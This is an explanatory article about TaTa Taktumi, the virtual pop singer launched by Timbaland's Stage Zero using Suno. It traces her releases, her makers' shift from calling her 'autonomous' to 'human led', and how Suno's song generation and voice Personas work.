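# TaTa Taktumi, the AI-generated singer made by Timbaland

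## Timbaland, Suno and the release of TaTa's songs

TaTa Taktumi is a pink-haired virtual pop singer whom the American record producer Timbaland introduced in June 2025. He and two partners made her first songs with Suno, a program that generates complete recordings, including the singing. Their company, Stage Zero, released her debut single, "Glitch x Pulse", in October 2025. A Hong Kong label, Pacific Music Group, followed it with "Not So Bad" in May 2026. Over those months, her makers first called her an "autonomous" artist and later a "human led hybrid artist" with a real performer behind the character.

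Timbaland, whose real name is Timothy Mosley, comes from Virginia and has won four Grammy awards. Mix with the Masters, a company that sells recording lessons, dates his first full production credit to 1996, on the debut album of the R&B singer Ginuwine. Within two years he had also worked with Missy Elliott and Aaliyah. He later worked on Justin Timberlake's 2002 song "Cry Me a River" and on records with Jay-Z, Beyoncé, Madonna and Nelly Furtado. A producer like him composes the beat and much of the arrangement, and often has a large say in how a new singer sounds. He has also started music businesses before, including Beatclub, an online market for instrumental tracks that he opened in 2021 with his manager, Gary Marella.

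Suno, an American company, sells subscriptions to its music generator. A user types a description of a song or supplies lyrics, and the software produces a finished track with instruments and vocals. According to Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025), the software draws on large amounts of human-made music fed into it and produces a new song, which Suno calls a "generation", in under a minute. Users can also upload a recording and have the software extend it or build a whole song around it, which is mostly how Timbaland uses it for TaTa. When he joined Suno, the company was already in court with the three major record groups, which had sued it in mid-2024 over the recordings in its training data.

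### Virtual singers before TaTa

A virtual singer is a performer who appears as a drawn or computer-animated character, with a name, a look and usually an invented life story. The voices of the best-known virtual singers before TaTa all came from identifiable people.

Gorillaz and K/DA are groups of animated characters, but human performers record their songs in the ordinary way. Damon Albarn, the singer of the band Blur, and the comics artist Jamie Hewlett formed Gorillaz in 1998 as a group of four cartoon musicians. Albarn sings the part of the frontman, 2-D, and guest singers and rappers appear under their own names. Riot Games, the publisher of the video game *League of Legends*, launched K/DA, a girl group of game characters, in 2018 with the song "Pop/Stars", which Madison Beer, Jaira Burns and two members of the K-pop group (G)I-dle sang.

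Hatsune Miku is further removed from a human singer. The Japanese company Crypton Future Media released her in 2007 as a voice for Vocaloid, Yamaha's singing synthesiser. The voice actress Saki Fujita recorded a stock of short speech sounds, which the software joins at whatever pitch and length the user enters. Miku's voice therefore comes from one known person, who recorded it for that purpose. In the original program, the user writes both the tune and the words.

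TaTa's makers said in 2025 that her voice had no such source and first appeared in a song that Suno had generated. Timbaland liked the voice and kept it for later songs using a Suno feature called Personas. Suno also supplied some of the music around it. TaTa differed from Miku in relying on the software for both her voice and some of her music, and Timbaland's publicity emphasized this difference.

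### Timbaland's position at Suno

Suno announced its partnership with Timbaland in October 2024, saying he had been one of the program's top users for months. He became a "strategic advisor" with a part in day-to-day product development and creative direction, according to the press release reprinted in The Baja Post's *Timbalad becomes strategic advisor to leading AI music company suno*. To start the partnership, Timbaland previewed a single, "Love Again", only on Suno and invited users to remix it for more than $100,000 in prizes and a chance that he would release the two best remixes on streaming services.

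Reporters have since given Timbaland other titles. *Rolling Stone*'s launch report, which appears in Rolling Stone India as *Timbaland's New Artist Is Young, Photogenic — and Not Human*, called him a "creative advisor". In July 2026 the NPR host Ayesha Rascoe called him "creative director" of an AI platform, which she did not name, while interviewing him for a segment published by Alabama Public Radio as *Timbaland and Chloe Bailey discuss their new mixtape 'Resurrection'* (2026). "Strategic adviser" is the better title, since it comes from the original announcement and the trade press was still using it in March 2026. The other titles probably grew out of the creative duties described in the announcement. Suno's chief executive is Mikey Shulman, not Timbaland.

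### Stage Zero, its founders and A-Pop

By the spring of 2025, Timbaland was telling *Billboard* that work that once took him three months now took two days. On 5 June he announced Stage Zero, a company built around this way of working. Music Business Worldwide's *Timbaland launches AI music company Stage Zero, with first AI artist, TaTa* names three founders. Timbaland provides the demos and musical direction. Rocky Mudaliar is a film producer whose credits include the documentaries *Bisping* and *Breaking Olympia*, and the two first met to discuss a film about Timbaland's career. Zayd Portillo, an AI music strategist and Timbaland's creative partner, developed with him the method of combining demos, Suno and human-written lyrics.

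Portillo also advises Suno, so two of Stage Zero's three founders advise the firm whose software it depends on. Stage Zero is nevertheless a separate company, which *Rolling Stone* called "entirely independent". Its early publicity was open about the connection and made TaTa a good advertisement for Suno's product. The promotional text in Outloud Culture's *Trailer* (2025) credited Suno with TaTa's voice, sound and personality, and promised that her first song and video would be available on Suno.

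The founders meant TaTa to be the first of many. They told *Rolling Stone* they hoped their characters would become virtual influencers (invented personalities with a social media following) and go on to star in films and television. Mudaliar compared doubters to people who, ten years earlier, could not imagine YouTubers becoming bigger than actors. In his launch statement, he predicted artists made of "IP, code, and robotics". IP, or intellectual property, here means a character that a company owns. That ownership could make the business valuable, because the company can, in principle, put its star into a film, a game and an advertisement at once. According to the July 2025 publicity, each character would have a history and a catalogue of songs, and would be influenced by audiences "in real-time". When Music Business Worldwide reported on TaTa's new label eight months later, it named no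 second Stage Zero act.

The founders also claimed a genre, A-Pop. Mudaliar told *Rolling Stone* that the name stands for "artificial pop", and Timbaland called TaTa its "first icon". The name follows the pattern of K-pop and J-pop, but it refers to a method of production rather than a country's music industry. The launch statements do not link it to any particular rhythm, instrument or song form, and people who wrote about the first A-Pop single mostly heard Timbaland's style in it. Ratings Game Music's *Timbaland Introduces Hybrid Artist Tata Taktumi with New Single "Pulse X Glitch"* (2025) praised his "signature bounce". So far, A-Pop is more a brand for one performer than a style listeners could recognize by ear. The publicity for "Not So Bad" in 2026 did not use the term.

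Several articles from the summer of 2026 treat the launch as new, which has confused the dates. *Ces deux artistes mondialement connus assument de proposer de la musique générée* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026), published by the French site Clubic on 17 August 2026, paired Timbaland's virtual star with the rapper Tyga's use of AI on an album. *Az AI zene hivatalosan is elérte a mainstreamet*, published the same day by the Hungarian site PCWPlus, made the same pairing and called it a trend. Stage Zero was fourteen months old by then. *首位"纯血"AI艺人诞生，虚拟偶像迎来分水岭？* (李, 2026), which the Chinese portal Sina dated 13 June 2026, describes the launch as recent and says that TaTa's first single, "Her", is about to come out. TaTa's first single had already been out for eight months by that date, under another name, so Sina very likely republished a text from June 2025.

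### "Glitch x Pulse"

In July 2025 Stage Zero released a trailer for TaTa's debut, then titled "Pulse x Glitch", showing a spaceship, strange creatures and TaTa in futuristic clothes. The title later became "Glitch x Pulse", but Ratings Game Music still used the original in its review of 9 October, which gave the track five stars out of five. The review describes a first half with glitchy textures, a dance beat and a high-pitched chorus, and a second half with heavier bass, in which TaTa raps about money and success. It calls her a "hybrid artist", five months before that label became central to her marketing. The only reader comment below the review asked for "real voices".

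The video mixes live performers with AI-generated images. Complex's *Timbaland Debuts Music Video for AI Artist Tata's "Glitch X Pulse"* names Mike Ho as the director and says that Timbaland and the Jabbawockeez, a masked dance crew, appear alongside TaTa.

Reports disagree about the day "Glitch X Pulse" came out. Bombshell by Bleu's *Timbaland & AI Pop Artist TaTa Debut "Glitch X Pulse"* (2025) gives 10 October, while The Express Tribune's *Timbaland unveils AI star TaTa Taktumi in soulless new music video* (2025) gives 14 October. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, published its story on 15 October, five days before Bombshell by Bleu, which favours the later date. But 10 October was a Friday, when labels normally release new music, and that date fits with a review of the song on the Thursday. The 10th is therefore the more likely date for the song. The video may have come out the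 same day or a few days later, so the only safe date for both is October 2025.

A newspaper profile followed. The Smash Magazine's *Timbaland Introduces His Latest Protégée, An A.I. Pop Singer* reports a video call in which Timbaland, with Portillo and Mudaliar beside him, called TaTa "artist development, re engineered". The fan blog The Timbaland Passion quotes the same remark, and another about "verbalizing music", in *TaTa Taktumi & Timbaland Are Cooking Up A Full A.I. Album* (2025), and credits them to an interview with *The New York Times*. The magazine's article is therefore almost certainly a reworded copy of the *Times* profile, which must have appeared between October 2025, when the single came out, and December, when the blog quoted it.

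The blog also reports a second song, "Rack It Up", with the Brooklyn rapper Fivio Foreign, and says a full TaTa album is under way. It is a fan site, so it is weak evidence for either claim. Music Business Worldwide mentioned only "Glitch x Pulse" when it summarized her releases the following March, and the next record her new label promoted was a single, not an album.

### Pacific Music Group and "Not So Bad"

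The American singer Ne-Yo, the Indian singer Sonu Nigam, the rapper MC Jin and Jonathan Serbin, a former co-president of Warner Music Asia, founded TaTa's label, Pacific Music Group, in 2025 to build the careers of Asian performers. It announced its agreement with Stage Zero on 25 March 2026, the date on KCrush's *Pacific Music Group Named Exclusive Asia Manager and Worldwide Label* (2026) and Aurelius's *Pacific Music Group partners with Timbaland's hybrid artist TaTa* (2026). The Korean announcement came on 30 March, according to Kim's *Pacific Music Group Partners with Stage Zero for Exclusive Management*. Under the agreement, the company releases all of TaTa's new music worldwide and is her exclusive manager in Asia, where it also handles her media, partnerships and long-term marketing.

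Timbaland's documented part in promoting TaTa that month was a statement for this announcement. He said she stood for "a shift towards hyper creativity" and would open the way for a new generation of artists. He also said Stage Zero let ideas take shape across music, visuals and identity at the same time, "sometimes even in reverse order". That description fits TaTa, whose voice and name were public well before anyone acknowledged a person behind them.

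In March, Pacific Music Group acknowledged that there was a human artist behind TaTa, saying that she was of Filipino heritage and that her identity would stay private. Music Business Worldwide's *Timbaland's AI artist TaTa Taktumi signs with Ne-Yo's Pacific Music Group* points out that *The New York Times* had already reported that such a person existed, so the label was confirming that report and adding her heritage. The label had a clear commercial reason. Serbin said that revealing her human identity "creates the perfect bridge into Asia", and he called the signing a homecoming. Aurelius thought that the heritage gave the launch more cultural weight, but he found the debate about hybrid artists "still messy" and left open whether audiences would accept them.

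"Not So Bad" came out in May 2026. Manila Bulletin's *Tata Taktumi embraces AI as creative partner on new single* (2026) called the release recent on 1 June. Most of the coverage, including Bandwagon's *AI-powered hybrid artist Tata Taktumi unveils single 'Not So Bad'*, repeats one press release. Arkadymac's *New single marks the latest project under the creative direction* reproduces it almost in full, including a stray "Quote for approval" label before TaTa's remarks. According to the press release, the single uses her "real vocals", people wrote and produced it, and AI was used only to rework human-made ideas into new sounds and arrangements. Tapaganao (2026), in *Tata Taktumi fuses human talent, AI production in new single*, repeats the claim that the performer is a Filipino-American who joined as a dancer through the Jabbawockeez network. These articles all rely on the label's account,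 so they don't independently confirm it. If the account is right, the TaTa of "Not So Bad" is a character with an ordinary vocalist behind her, which makes her more like K/DA than the singer of June 2025.

Since then, the news has been more about Timbaland than TaTa. Interspace Music's *Timbaland Signs With Indie-Pop!, Ellie Goulding Returns to WME* reported that he signed with a new management company, Indie-Pop!, in mid-2026. In July he released *Resurrection*, an R&B mixtape with the singer Chloe Bailey. In the NPR interview about it, Rascoe asked him what part AI should play in the music industry. He said he loved it as a tool but that it needed some regulation, and that it should be "its own thing" and not "blended in with Spotify". Stage Zero had not kept TaTa's music separate in this way, as Bombshell by Bleu had reported in October 2025 that "Glitch x Pulse" was available on all streaming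 platforms.

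## How the songs and the voice are made

According to Rolling Stone India, Timbaland and Portillo made TaTa's 2025 songs by first uploading one of Timbaland's demos to Suno and adding human-written lyrics last. This account dates from the launch in June 2025 and covers only the early songs, since the label claims that a person sang on "Not So Bad".

### From demo to finished song

Timbaland makes the demo by conventional means. NextShark's *Timbaland debuts an AI-generated ‘Asian’ pop singer* reports that Stage Zero uploads the stems, while Rolling Stone India, whose report draws on interviews with the founders, mentions only demos. In both accounts, Suno starts from music Timbaland has already composed. Some of that music was probably old. Portillo said they had "stacks of music that needed to be finished", and that the TaTa songs were getting finished faster than the rest. In 2006, Timbaland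 told *The Guardian* that he kept a vault of about a thousand reels of unused music, a remark Michigan Public recalled when TaTa launched.

Suno can work from an uploaded recording in several ways. Its Extend tool continues the recording from a chosen moment. Its Covers tool keeps the melody and changes the style, so a slow R&B track can become dance music. Rolling Stone India doesn't name the tool behind TaTa's songs, but Covers is more likely than Extend. MusicRadar's *This is not something to be afraid of* describes a video in which Timbaland uses Covers to turn "Love Again" into several other styles, and Michigan Public says the TaTa demos also came back in other styles. According to the release notes in Suno's *What’s New*, some users had also turned instrumentals into songs with vocals by running them through Covers with added lyrics. That would suit a producer with unfinished beats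 and no vocalist. The first upload tool accepted clips of 6 to 60 seconds, but by June 2025 the limit was eight minutes, long enough for a complete demo.

Suno returns two songs for each request, and the user keeps one or changes the request and tries again. Timbaland said the software is "like an assistant" in a clip that the radio programme Science Friday played in *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026). He said he asks it how it would rearrange his drums, and sometimes gets an arrangement he would never have thought of.

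Adding the lyrics requires generating new audio, because editing the displayed lyrics doesn't change the words in the recording, according to Suno's release notes. The songwriters supply the words, but the software sets the phrasing, the accents and the breaths. It may also set part of the tune if the demo has no vocal melody. For repairs, Suno had a tool called Replace Section, which regenerated a passage of 10 to 30 seconds and offered two versions. Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, later announced that users could change a single word by asking in ordinary language.

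NextShark mentions "human songwriters", but neither it nor Rolling Stone India names the people who wrote TaTa's lyrics.

### How a generation became TaTa's voice

Timbaland told *Rolling Stone* that he found the voice Suno had generated "amazing". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Timbaland and Suno present TaTa, first pop star created by artificial intelligence* adds that it stood out from thousands of generated voices after a few sessions. "Thousands" may be a loose figure, but it is possible. Suno makes two songs per request, so two thousand voices would take a thousand requests and, at half a minute each, about 17 hours of listening. Timbaland said in 2024 that he spent more than ten hours a day on Suno.

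Suno users could not at first count on hearing the same singer again, because a new request usually produced a new voice. Suno released Personas to address this on 31 October 2024 (Suno, *Introducing Personas*, 2024). Timbaland announced TaTa on 5 June 2025, so he must have saved her voice in the seven months between.

According to Suno's *What are Personas?*, the user opens a finished song, selects "Make Persona", and gives the result a name, a picture and a description. When the user later chooses that Persona for a new song, Suno fills in the style description from the original. Other users can also use the Persona unless its maker makes it private. Tom's Guide's *Suno launches Personas* noted that the name and picture appear beside a track as if the Persona were its performer. Any paying subscriber could therefore make a simple AI artist in a few minutes.

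Suno describes a Persona as saving a song's "vocals, style, vibe" together, so a Persona made from a dance track carries over some of the track's style along with the voice. A Persona produces a new performance that resembles the old one, so it gives the user less control than Hatsune Miku's software, which can repeat a performance exactly.

Suno's Personas feature has changed a good deal since TaTa's debut. In *Suno v5.5*, Shulman (2026) announced in March that subscribers could put their own singing voice into generated songs with a tool called Voices. According to Suno's *Voices*, a subscriber records or uploads between 15 seconds and four minutes of audio, then reads a phrase aloud so that the software can check that the speaker and the singer are the same person. The Voices button has replaced the Personas button, but the older personas are still available in the new menu as "Style Personas",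 according to Suno's *Voices FAQ*.

If TaTa's 2025 voice really had no human source, nobody can read the phrase for this check in that voice, and Stage Zero would have to keep using a Style Persona. If the performer behind the character also sings, she could register her own voice and have Suno generate songs with it.

In September 2026, Suno retired every model older than v6. Suno's *v6 FAQ* says users' old songs remain in their libraries, but only v6 can now make new ones. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, said in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) that the company had built v6 from the ground up. The model that first produced TaTa's voice is therefore out of use, and anyone who opens her Persona today gets a different model's version of that voice.

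### How a song generator works

Suno has not published the design of v6. Its announcement lists features, and Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, pointed out that the company did not explain how it trained the models. But other developers have described their song generators in detail, and most follow the same procedure. They compress recordings into short codes, train a model to produce new codes that fit a request, and turn those codes back into sound. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) explain the main versions of this procedure in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*.

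A digital recording is a long list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. A song contains millions of them, and a model that predicted them one at a time would be very slow, and its music could easily become incoherent. Developers therefore use a neural codec, which Kyutai's *Neural audio codecs* calls the de facto standard for getting audio into and out of language models. The codec's encoder turns sound into a much shorter series of whole numbers, called tokens, and its decoder turns the tokens back into sound. Developers train the two together on real recordings until the decoder's output is close to the original sound.

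Meta's MusicGen, for example, is an instrumental generator released in 2023. Its codec splits each second of audio, which contains 32,000 samples, into 50 frames of 640 samples. It describes each frame with four tokens, and each token points to one of 2,048 entries in a table.

The four tokens work as a rough description followed by three corrections. The encoder first turns the frame into a list of numbers, *e*. The codec finds the nearest entry in the first table, *c*₁, and subtracts it. It then looks up the remainder, *e* − *c*₁, in the second table, subtracts the nearest entry there, and repeats this twice more. The decoder receives the sum of the four entries:

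*e* ≈ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄

Suppose a frame were the single number 7.38. A first table of whole numbers would give 7, leaving 0.38. A second table of tenths would give 0.4, leaving −0.02, which a third table of hundredths could supply exactly. Engineers call this method residual vector quantization. If the codec drops the last tokens, the sound becomes coarser but stays recognizable.

For a three-minute song, MusicGen's settings would give the following totals:

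| Quantity | Per second | Three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 32,000 | 5,760,000 |
| Frames | 50 | 9,000 |
| Tokens | 200 | 36,000 |
| Bits needed to store the tokens | 2,200 | 396,000 |

Each token represents 160 samples and takes 11 bits, enough to specify one of 2,048 entries, so the whole song fits into about 50 kilobytes. The same mono recording at 16 bits a sample would take 11.5 megabytes, more than two hundred times as much. The decoder has to fill in the detail that the codec discarded.

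#### Prediction and diffusion

Once a recording is a series of tokens, a developer can train a transformer on it, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots. The transformer learns to estimate which token comes next, given all the earlier ones and the user's request. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the tokens of a song and *c* is the request, the probability of the whole song is a product of such estimates:

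*p*(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ | *c*) = *p*(*u*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*u*₂ | *u*₁, *c*) × … × *p*(*u*ₙ | *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁, *c*)

To make a song, the program draws a first token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the series, and draws the next. This is called autoregression. Because the draws are random, the same request can produce two different songs, and a voice that Timbaland liked might not appear again without a Persona.

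MusicGen saves time by generating one token at each of the four levels in every step, with each level running one step behind the level above. A three-minute song would then take 9,003 steps instead of 36,000.

A diffusion model usually handles lists of continuous numbers instead of tokens. It starts with random noise for the whole excerpt and removes some of the noise at each step, until the result resembles the compressed form of a real recording. Every step changes the beginning, middle and end of the excerpt together, whereas an autoregressive model finishes the opening before it reaches the chorus. Google's Lyria 3 is a diffusion model that makes 30-second clips with singing, according to *Gemini’s Music Generator*.

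#### Lyrics, style and reference audio

The request, *c*, can include a style description, lyrics and reference audio. A separate network converts a style description, such as "dance pop, female vocal", into numbers that the generator can use. Some systems use a network trained to match recordings with their descriptions, such as MuLan, which was trained on 44 million recordings. The lyrics enter as text, and the model learns during training how to fit syllables to music. Reference audio goes through an encoder, and the generator then continues it or borrows from it.

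An uploaded demo is reference audio, and the song behind a Persona very likely is too. Suno has not explained how it feeds either one into its model, but a published system shows one way this can work. *YuE* (2025), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the research group MAP, presents an open model that takes lyrics, a description and a recording. In one example, the model turns a Japanese city-pop song into an English rap and keeps the original accompaniment. Timbaland asks Suno for something similar, using his own demo as the recording.

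#### Open song models since 2020

OpenAI's Jukebox generated full songs with singing in 2020, before Suno, but at low fidelity and after hours of computing. By 2025, open models had made generating complete songs far more practical. YuE, built on the architecture of Meta's language model LLaMA 2, makes up to five minutes of music. *ACE-Step* (2025), a paper on another open song model, describes two others, SongGen, which uses a single transformer for voice and accompaniment, and DiffRhythm, which makes full songs by diffusion. *HeartMuLa* (2026) extended the length to six minutes and combined lyrics, style descriptions and reference audio in one open system.

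Several newer systems use both methods in turn. A language model first writes a plan of the song in tokens that carry musical content, and a diffusion model then turns the plan into detailed sound. Qwen-Music, from 2026, uses only 25 tokens a second for its plan. Its developers trained those tokens to preserve the words and the pitch, and left the remaining detail to the diffusion model. A three-minute song takes 4,500 tokens, an eighth of MusicGen's total, and the shorter sequence makes it easier for the language model to keep the verses and choruses in order. Modrzejewski and colleagues caution, though, that published comparisons can't establish which design choices caused the improvements, because the systems also differ in data and size.

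### What Suno has disclosed about its own models

Suno's early open model, Bark, was autoregressive. On a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Ginev quoted Bark's documentation, which describes a "GPT style architecture" that works on tokens from EnCodec, the same type of codec that MusicGen uses. According to the documentation, Bark could depart from a script in unexpected ways. Bark mainly produced speech, and it is too old to be a good guide to v6.

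Shulman has been more open in interviews. In Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025), he confirmed that Suno used transformers and had spent a lot of time finding the right tokens for music. In a deliberately crude comparison, he suggested that autoregression makes beautiful music that sounds badly recorded, while diffusion makes well-recorded elevator music. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, he explained that Suno chose autoregression because it wanted complete songs more than crisp sound. Both interviews predate v6, the current model, which probably works the same way.

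In the podcast, Shulman also went through a sample request for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. A language model writes lyrics about the trip and expands "'90s hip hop" into a fuller style description. The music model then turns the lyrics and description into sound. For TaTa, human writers did the first step instead of a language model.

The music model has no separate parts for singers and instruments. Shulman said that Suno models "everything as sound", sampled 48,000 times a second, because built-in musical rules would limit what the software could produce. A model restricted to the twelve notes of Western music, for example, could not produce any others. If that describes the version Timbaland used, TaTa's singing and her backing track were generated together as one mixed recording. A producer who wanted only her voice would have to extract it afterwards, and Suno sells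 a tool that splits a finished song into up to twelve stems.

### Voice drift, long songs and fine control

Suno's first clips lasted 12.5 seconds and didn't always follow the user's words. Length is mostly no longer a problem, but keeping a song consistent is still harder than making it long. In its v6 FAQ, Suno recommends a more expensive setting, Max Mode, for songs longer than two minutes and for keeping the vocals and style steady throughout a track. This suggests that the standard setting doesn't always keep the voice steady. A typical pop single lasts about three minutes, so a TaTa song would usually be long enough for Suno to recommend Max Mode.

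Keeping the voice the same from song to song is a separate problem, and a more serious one for an artist who is meant to have a career. Jack Righteous' *Suno AI Personas Update Dec 2025*, a user's guide, reports that Suno announced an update in December 2025 to make Persona vocals more consistent. "Glitch x Pulse" had come out two months earlier, so TaTa's makers recorded her debut with the less consistent version. Even subscribers who use their own voices can get a singer who doesn't sound like them. Suno advises them to supply a clean recording and turn up a slider called Audio Influence, which makes the result follow the recording more closely. Its help pages give no figure for how closely a reused voice matches the original.

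Control over details is also incomplete. When Suno introduced Covers, it warned that the tool would sometimes return the original song unchanged. In January 2026, the HeartMuLa paper still called it an "open challenge" to control a complete song through style, lyrics and reference audio together. Timbaland combines similar inputs when he uploads a demo, chooses TaTa's Persona and adds a lyric. These inputs can conflict, as when the demo suggests one rhythm and the Persona's saved style suggests another.

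The compression also leaves audible traces. Kristin Robinson, who covers AI music for *Billboard*, told Science Friday in March 2026 that she still heard "a little bit of a scratchiness" in generated songs. Shulman admitted that people could once recognize a Suno song within a second by its poor sound. In diffusion systems, strong compression can damage the high frequencies and the stereo image.

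All of this is difficult to measure. For years researchers relied mainly on the Fréchet Audio Distance, which turns recordings into lists of numerical features and compares their average and spread in generated and real music. A low distance means the two collections are statistically alike. The metric doesn't measure whether one particular singer stays recognizable or whether a chorus returns at the right moment, and Modrzejewski and colleagues report that it agrees only weakly with human preferences. They found no standard test for full songs with lyrics. Suno relies on its users' choices, but Shulman said that even these predict little. If listeners preferred one new model by 10 per cent and another by 15 per cent, he said, people would not necessarily use the second more.

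### Timbaland on prompting and taste

Timbaland describes his part as telling the software what he hears in his head. His example in The Smash Magazine was a snare drum with "a fat bottom with 30 dBs of low end". An engineer at a mixing desk could follow that exactly, boosting the low frequencies of the snare alone by 30 decibels, which multiplies their power by a thousand. In a text request to Suno, the same words are part of a style description. They may make a heavy drum more likely, but if the model produces everything as one sound, it has no separate snare to boost. A demo conveys a rhythm much more exactly, which may be why Timbaland uploads one instead of just describing the song.

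Timbaland has called Suno "Baby Timbo" and credited it with ending a bad period in his work. In March 2025 he said that he could still make the drums, but that they didn't "hit the same way" with younger listeners. Suno gave him new arrangements for beats he already had. On this account, he uses his skill to make the demo and choose among versions, while the software does much of the arranging in between.

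Choosing is real work for a producer, who has always had to decide which singer to sign and which take to keep. Shulman has also said that the best music will always need human guidance. But choosing from finished versions gives less control than playing or singing, as the composer Laurie Spiegel, who wrote music software in the 1970s and 1980s, pointed out on Science Friday. She thought writing prompts was at the very first stage of becoming an art form, and compared it to writing notes on paper, another indirect way of making music. In her view, prompting lacks the immediate response of an instrument, because the user has to wait for a result and can't shape the sound while feeling it.

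Outsiders can't easily test how much Timbaland's wording contributes. He asked Brian Hiatt of *Rolling Stone* not to print the prompts he used for his songs, because he feared he might not hold copyright in them. Even with the prompts, nobody could repeat the sessions that produced TaTa, because the software drew its tokens at random and Suno has since withdrawn the models.

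## How the image and videos are made, and how much of TaTa is human

TaTa's makers have explained her songs in some detail but have said little about her pictures, and the software used to create her face is unknown. According to Rolling Stone India, they planned at her launch to give her a social media presence and to make her music videos with "various AI video tools", which they did not name. The Smash Magazine mentions several creative partners and an assortment of multimedia tools, but the only tool it names is Suno, a music generator.

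NextShark credited an early picture of TaTa to "MoCity Jones/SUNO". Picture credits usually name the maker first and then the supplier, so MoCity Jones is probably a visual artist and Suno probably gave the image to the press. If so, someone outside the three founders helped shape TaTa's appearance.

TaTa has to be recognizable in every picture, but an image generator can produce a different face each time it is given the same description. Suno had the same kind of inconsistency before Personas. Artists usually keep a face consistent by giving the generator earlier pictures of the character, or by training a small addition to the model on such pictures. Stage Zero has not said which method it uses, if either.

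It has also not disclosed who writes TaTa's posts or answers her followers. Particle.news' *Timbaland’s Stage Zero Debuts AI Artist TaTa With ‘Glitch x Pulse’ Video*, a news aggregator's summary, credits *Rolling Stone* with the claim that AI generates her "digital presence", but the magazine's launch report said this only about her voice and videos. A person may well run her accounts, as is normal for a virtual influencer.

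### The "Glitch x Pulse" video

Mike Ho's video places TaTa in a digital city with Timbaland and the masked dancers of the Jabbawockeez. Bombshell by Bleu describes the dancers cutting through streams of pixels in a city built of zeros and ones, and Particle.news compares the setting to *The Matrix*. Timbaland appears only briefly, but his appearance drew much of the anger online, as Blake reports in *Timbaland Blasted For Appearing In A.I. Artist's Music Video*.

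No published account goes through the video shot by shot, so telling filmed material from generated material is partly guesswork. Timbaland and the Jabbawockeez are real people, and the crew almost certainly filmed them. The city is computer imagery, but effects artists may have built some of it without AI, as they did with digital cities long before image generators existed. The masks make generated people harder to spot, because viewers can't check faces for the small flaws that often give them away.

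It is harder to tell whether TaTa's own body is filmed or generated. Complex says she dances alongside the Jabbawockeez. To make such a scene, a director can film a real dancer and change her face and hair with software, or generate the whole figure and insert it into the footage.

The label's later account makes a real dancer more likely. The press release for "Not So Bad", reprinted in full in Balita Viral Trending's *Tata Taktumi Releases New Single ‘Not So Bad’ via Pacific Music Group* (2026), says that the performer behind TaTa joined the project as a dancer and that her role started as "visual performance". She most likely gave that performance in "Glitch x Pulse". If she danced in it, TaTa's movements are a real person's and TaTa's face is at least partly generated.

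This would also explain a change in the plan. In June 2025, the founders expected AI tools to generate TaTa's videos. By September, Timbaland was calling her first video mostly human-made.

### From "autonomous" to "human led"

Timbaland spoke of AI as if it were alive before he announced TaTa. On a podcast in March 2025, he called it "the only entity that embodies a genuine soul right now", according to JAM'N 95.7's *Timbaland Signs AI Artist 'TaTa' After Launching New Entertainment Company* (2025). In his June launch statement, which Music Business Worldwide quoted, he said TaTa was "not an avatar" and "not a character", but "a living, learning, autonomous music artist built with AI".

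By the end of the summer, Timbaland was stressing the human share of the work, telling ABC News that it was "85% human, 15% AI", according to Bombshell by Bleu. He probably said this in its interview *Artist and producer Timbaland starts venture incorporating AI into music* (2025), dated 29 August.

According to Blake, Timbaland told *Variety* in September that TaTa was "I.P." and that Stage Zero was "like Walt Disney in music". This seems inconsistent with his launch statement three months earlier that TaTa wasn't a character, since Disney's business depends on characters that it owns.

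When the single came out in October, Stage Zero presented TaTa as an "AI-native pop artist", while Ratings Game Music called her the world's first hybrid artist. The Timbaland Passion quotes Timbaland telling *The New York Times*, "It's a hybrid." In 2025, "hybrid" mostly meant that people and software had worked on the music together.

Pacific Music Group gradually became more specific about what is human in TaTa. In March 2026, its press release described her as the first "part human" AI artist and acknowledged a real person behind her, Music Business Worldwide reported. But the profile KCrush printed with the announcement explained the phrase as "part human craft and creativity", which would fit almost any song a producer made with Suno. The May press release called TaTa a "human led hybrid artist" and said that a Filipino American artist performed her. Bandwagon still used "AI-powered"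 in its headline.

The label had another reason, besides the Asian market, to emphasize the people involved. Days after the March announcement, a photographer asked Ne-Yo, one of the label's founders, about the signing. He replied, "My label signed an AI artist?", according to Stereogum's *Timbaland’s AI Artist Signs With Ne-Yo’s Label, Which Is News To Ne-Yo*. He said he didn't object to an AI artist with real songwriters and producers behind it, but he called it "cheating" when people who only know how to write prompts make music that way. The May press release would satisfy him on nearly every point, though there is no evidence that his remarks influenced it.

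### The singer on "Not So Bad"

Nobody has publicly named the person whose vocals are on "Not So Bad". Manila Bulletin calls them TaTa's "actual vocals" but identifies the singer only as the artist behind the persona.

The label's two announcements put the stages of her career in opposite order. In March, Kim reported that TaTa was expanding into performance by working with the Jabbawockeez. In May, the label said she had started with them as a dancer and expanded into vocals. Both can be true if the March announcement was about the character and the May one about the performer. The label's claims are hard to check because it uses the same name for both.

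The voice on "Glitch x Pulse" probably came from Suno, though it is also possible that she sang on it. The March press release, issued when that song was TaTa's main release, referred to "the human voice and perspective at the heart of the music", which taken literally would mean that a person sang on it. The phrase was probably figurative, because the founders' account from June 2025 is more specific, naming the Suno feature that Timbaland used to keep the voice, and the May press release places her singing after her dancing.

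"Real vocals" could mean several things. The producers may have recorded her and added only ordinary effects. They may instead have used voice-conversion software to make her sound like the TaTa of 2025 while keeping her timing and melody. They could even have registered her voice with Suno's Voices tool, released two months earlier, and generated a performance from it, though "real vocals" would be a very loose description of the result. The press release says only that her vocals and performance "anchor" the song. An isolated recording of the vocal, or a live performance without a backing track, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

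Newspapers made the label's claim sound stronger than it was. The press release says the songwriting, creative direction, performance choices and final production "remained human-led", which allows some help from software at each stage. Manila Bulletin, for example, says they "remained firmly in human hands".

### Who decides what TaTa does

An autonomous artist would have to make at least some decisions about her work without a person's approval. The known facts about the main decisions are below.

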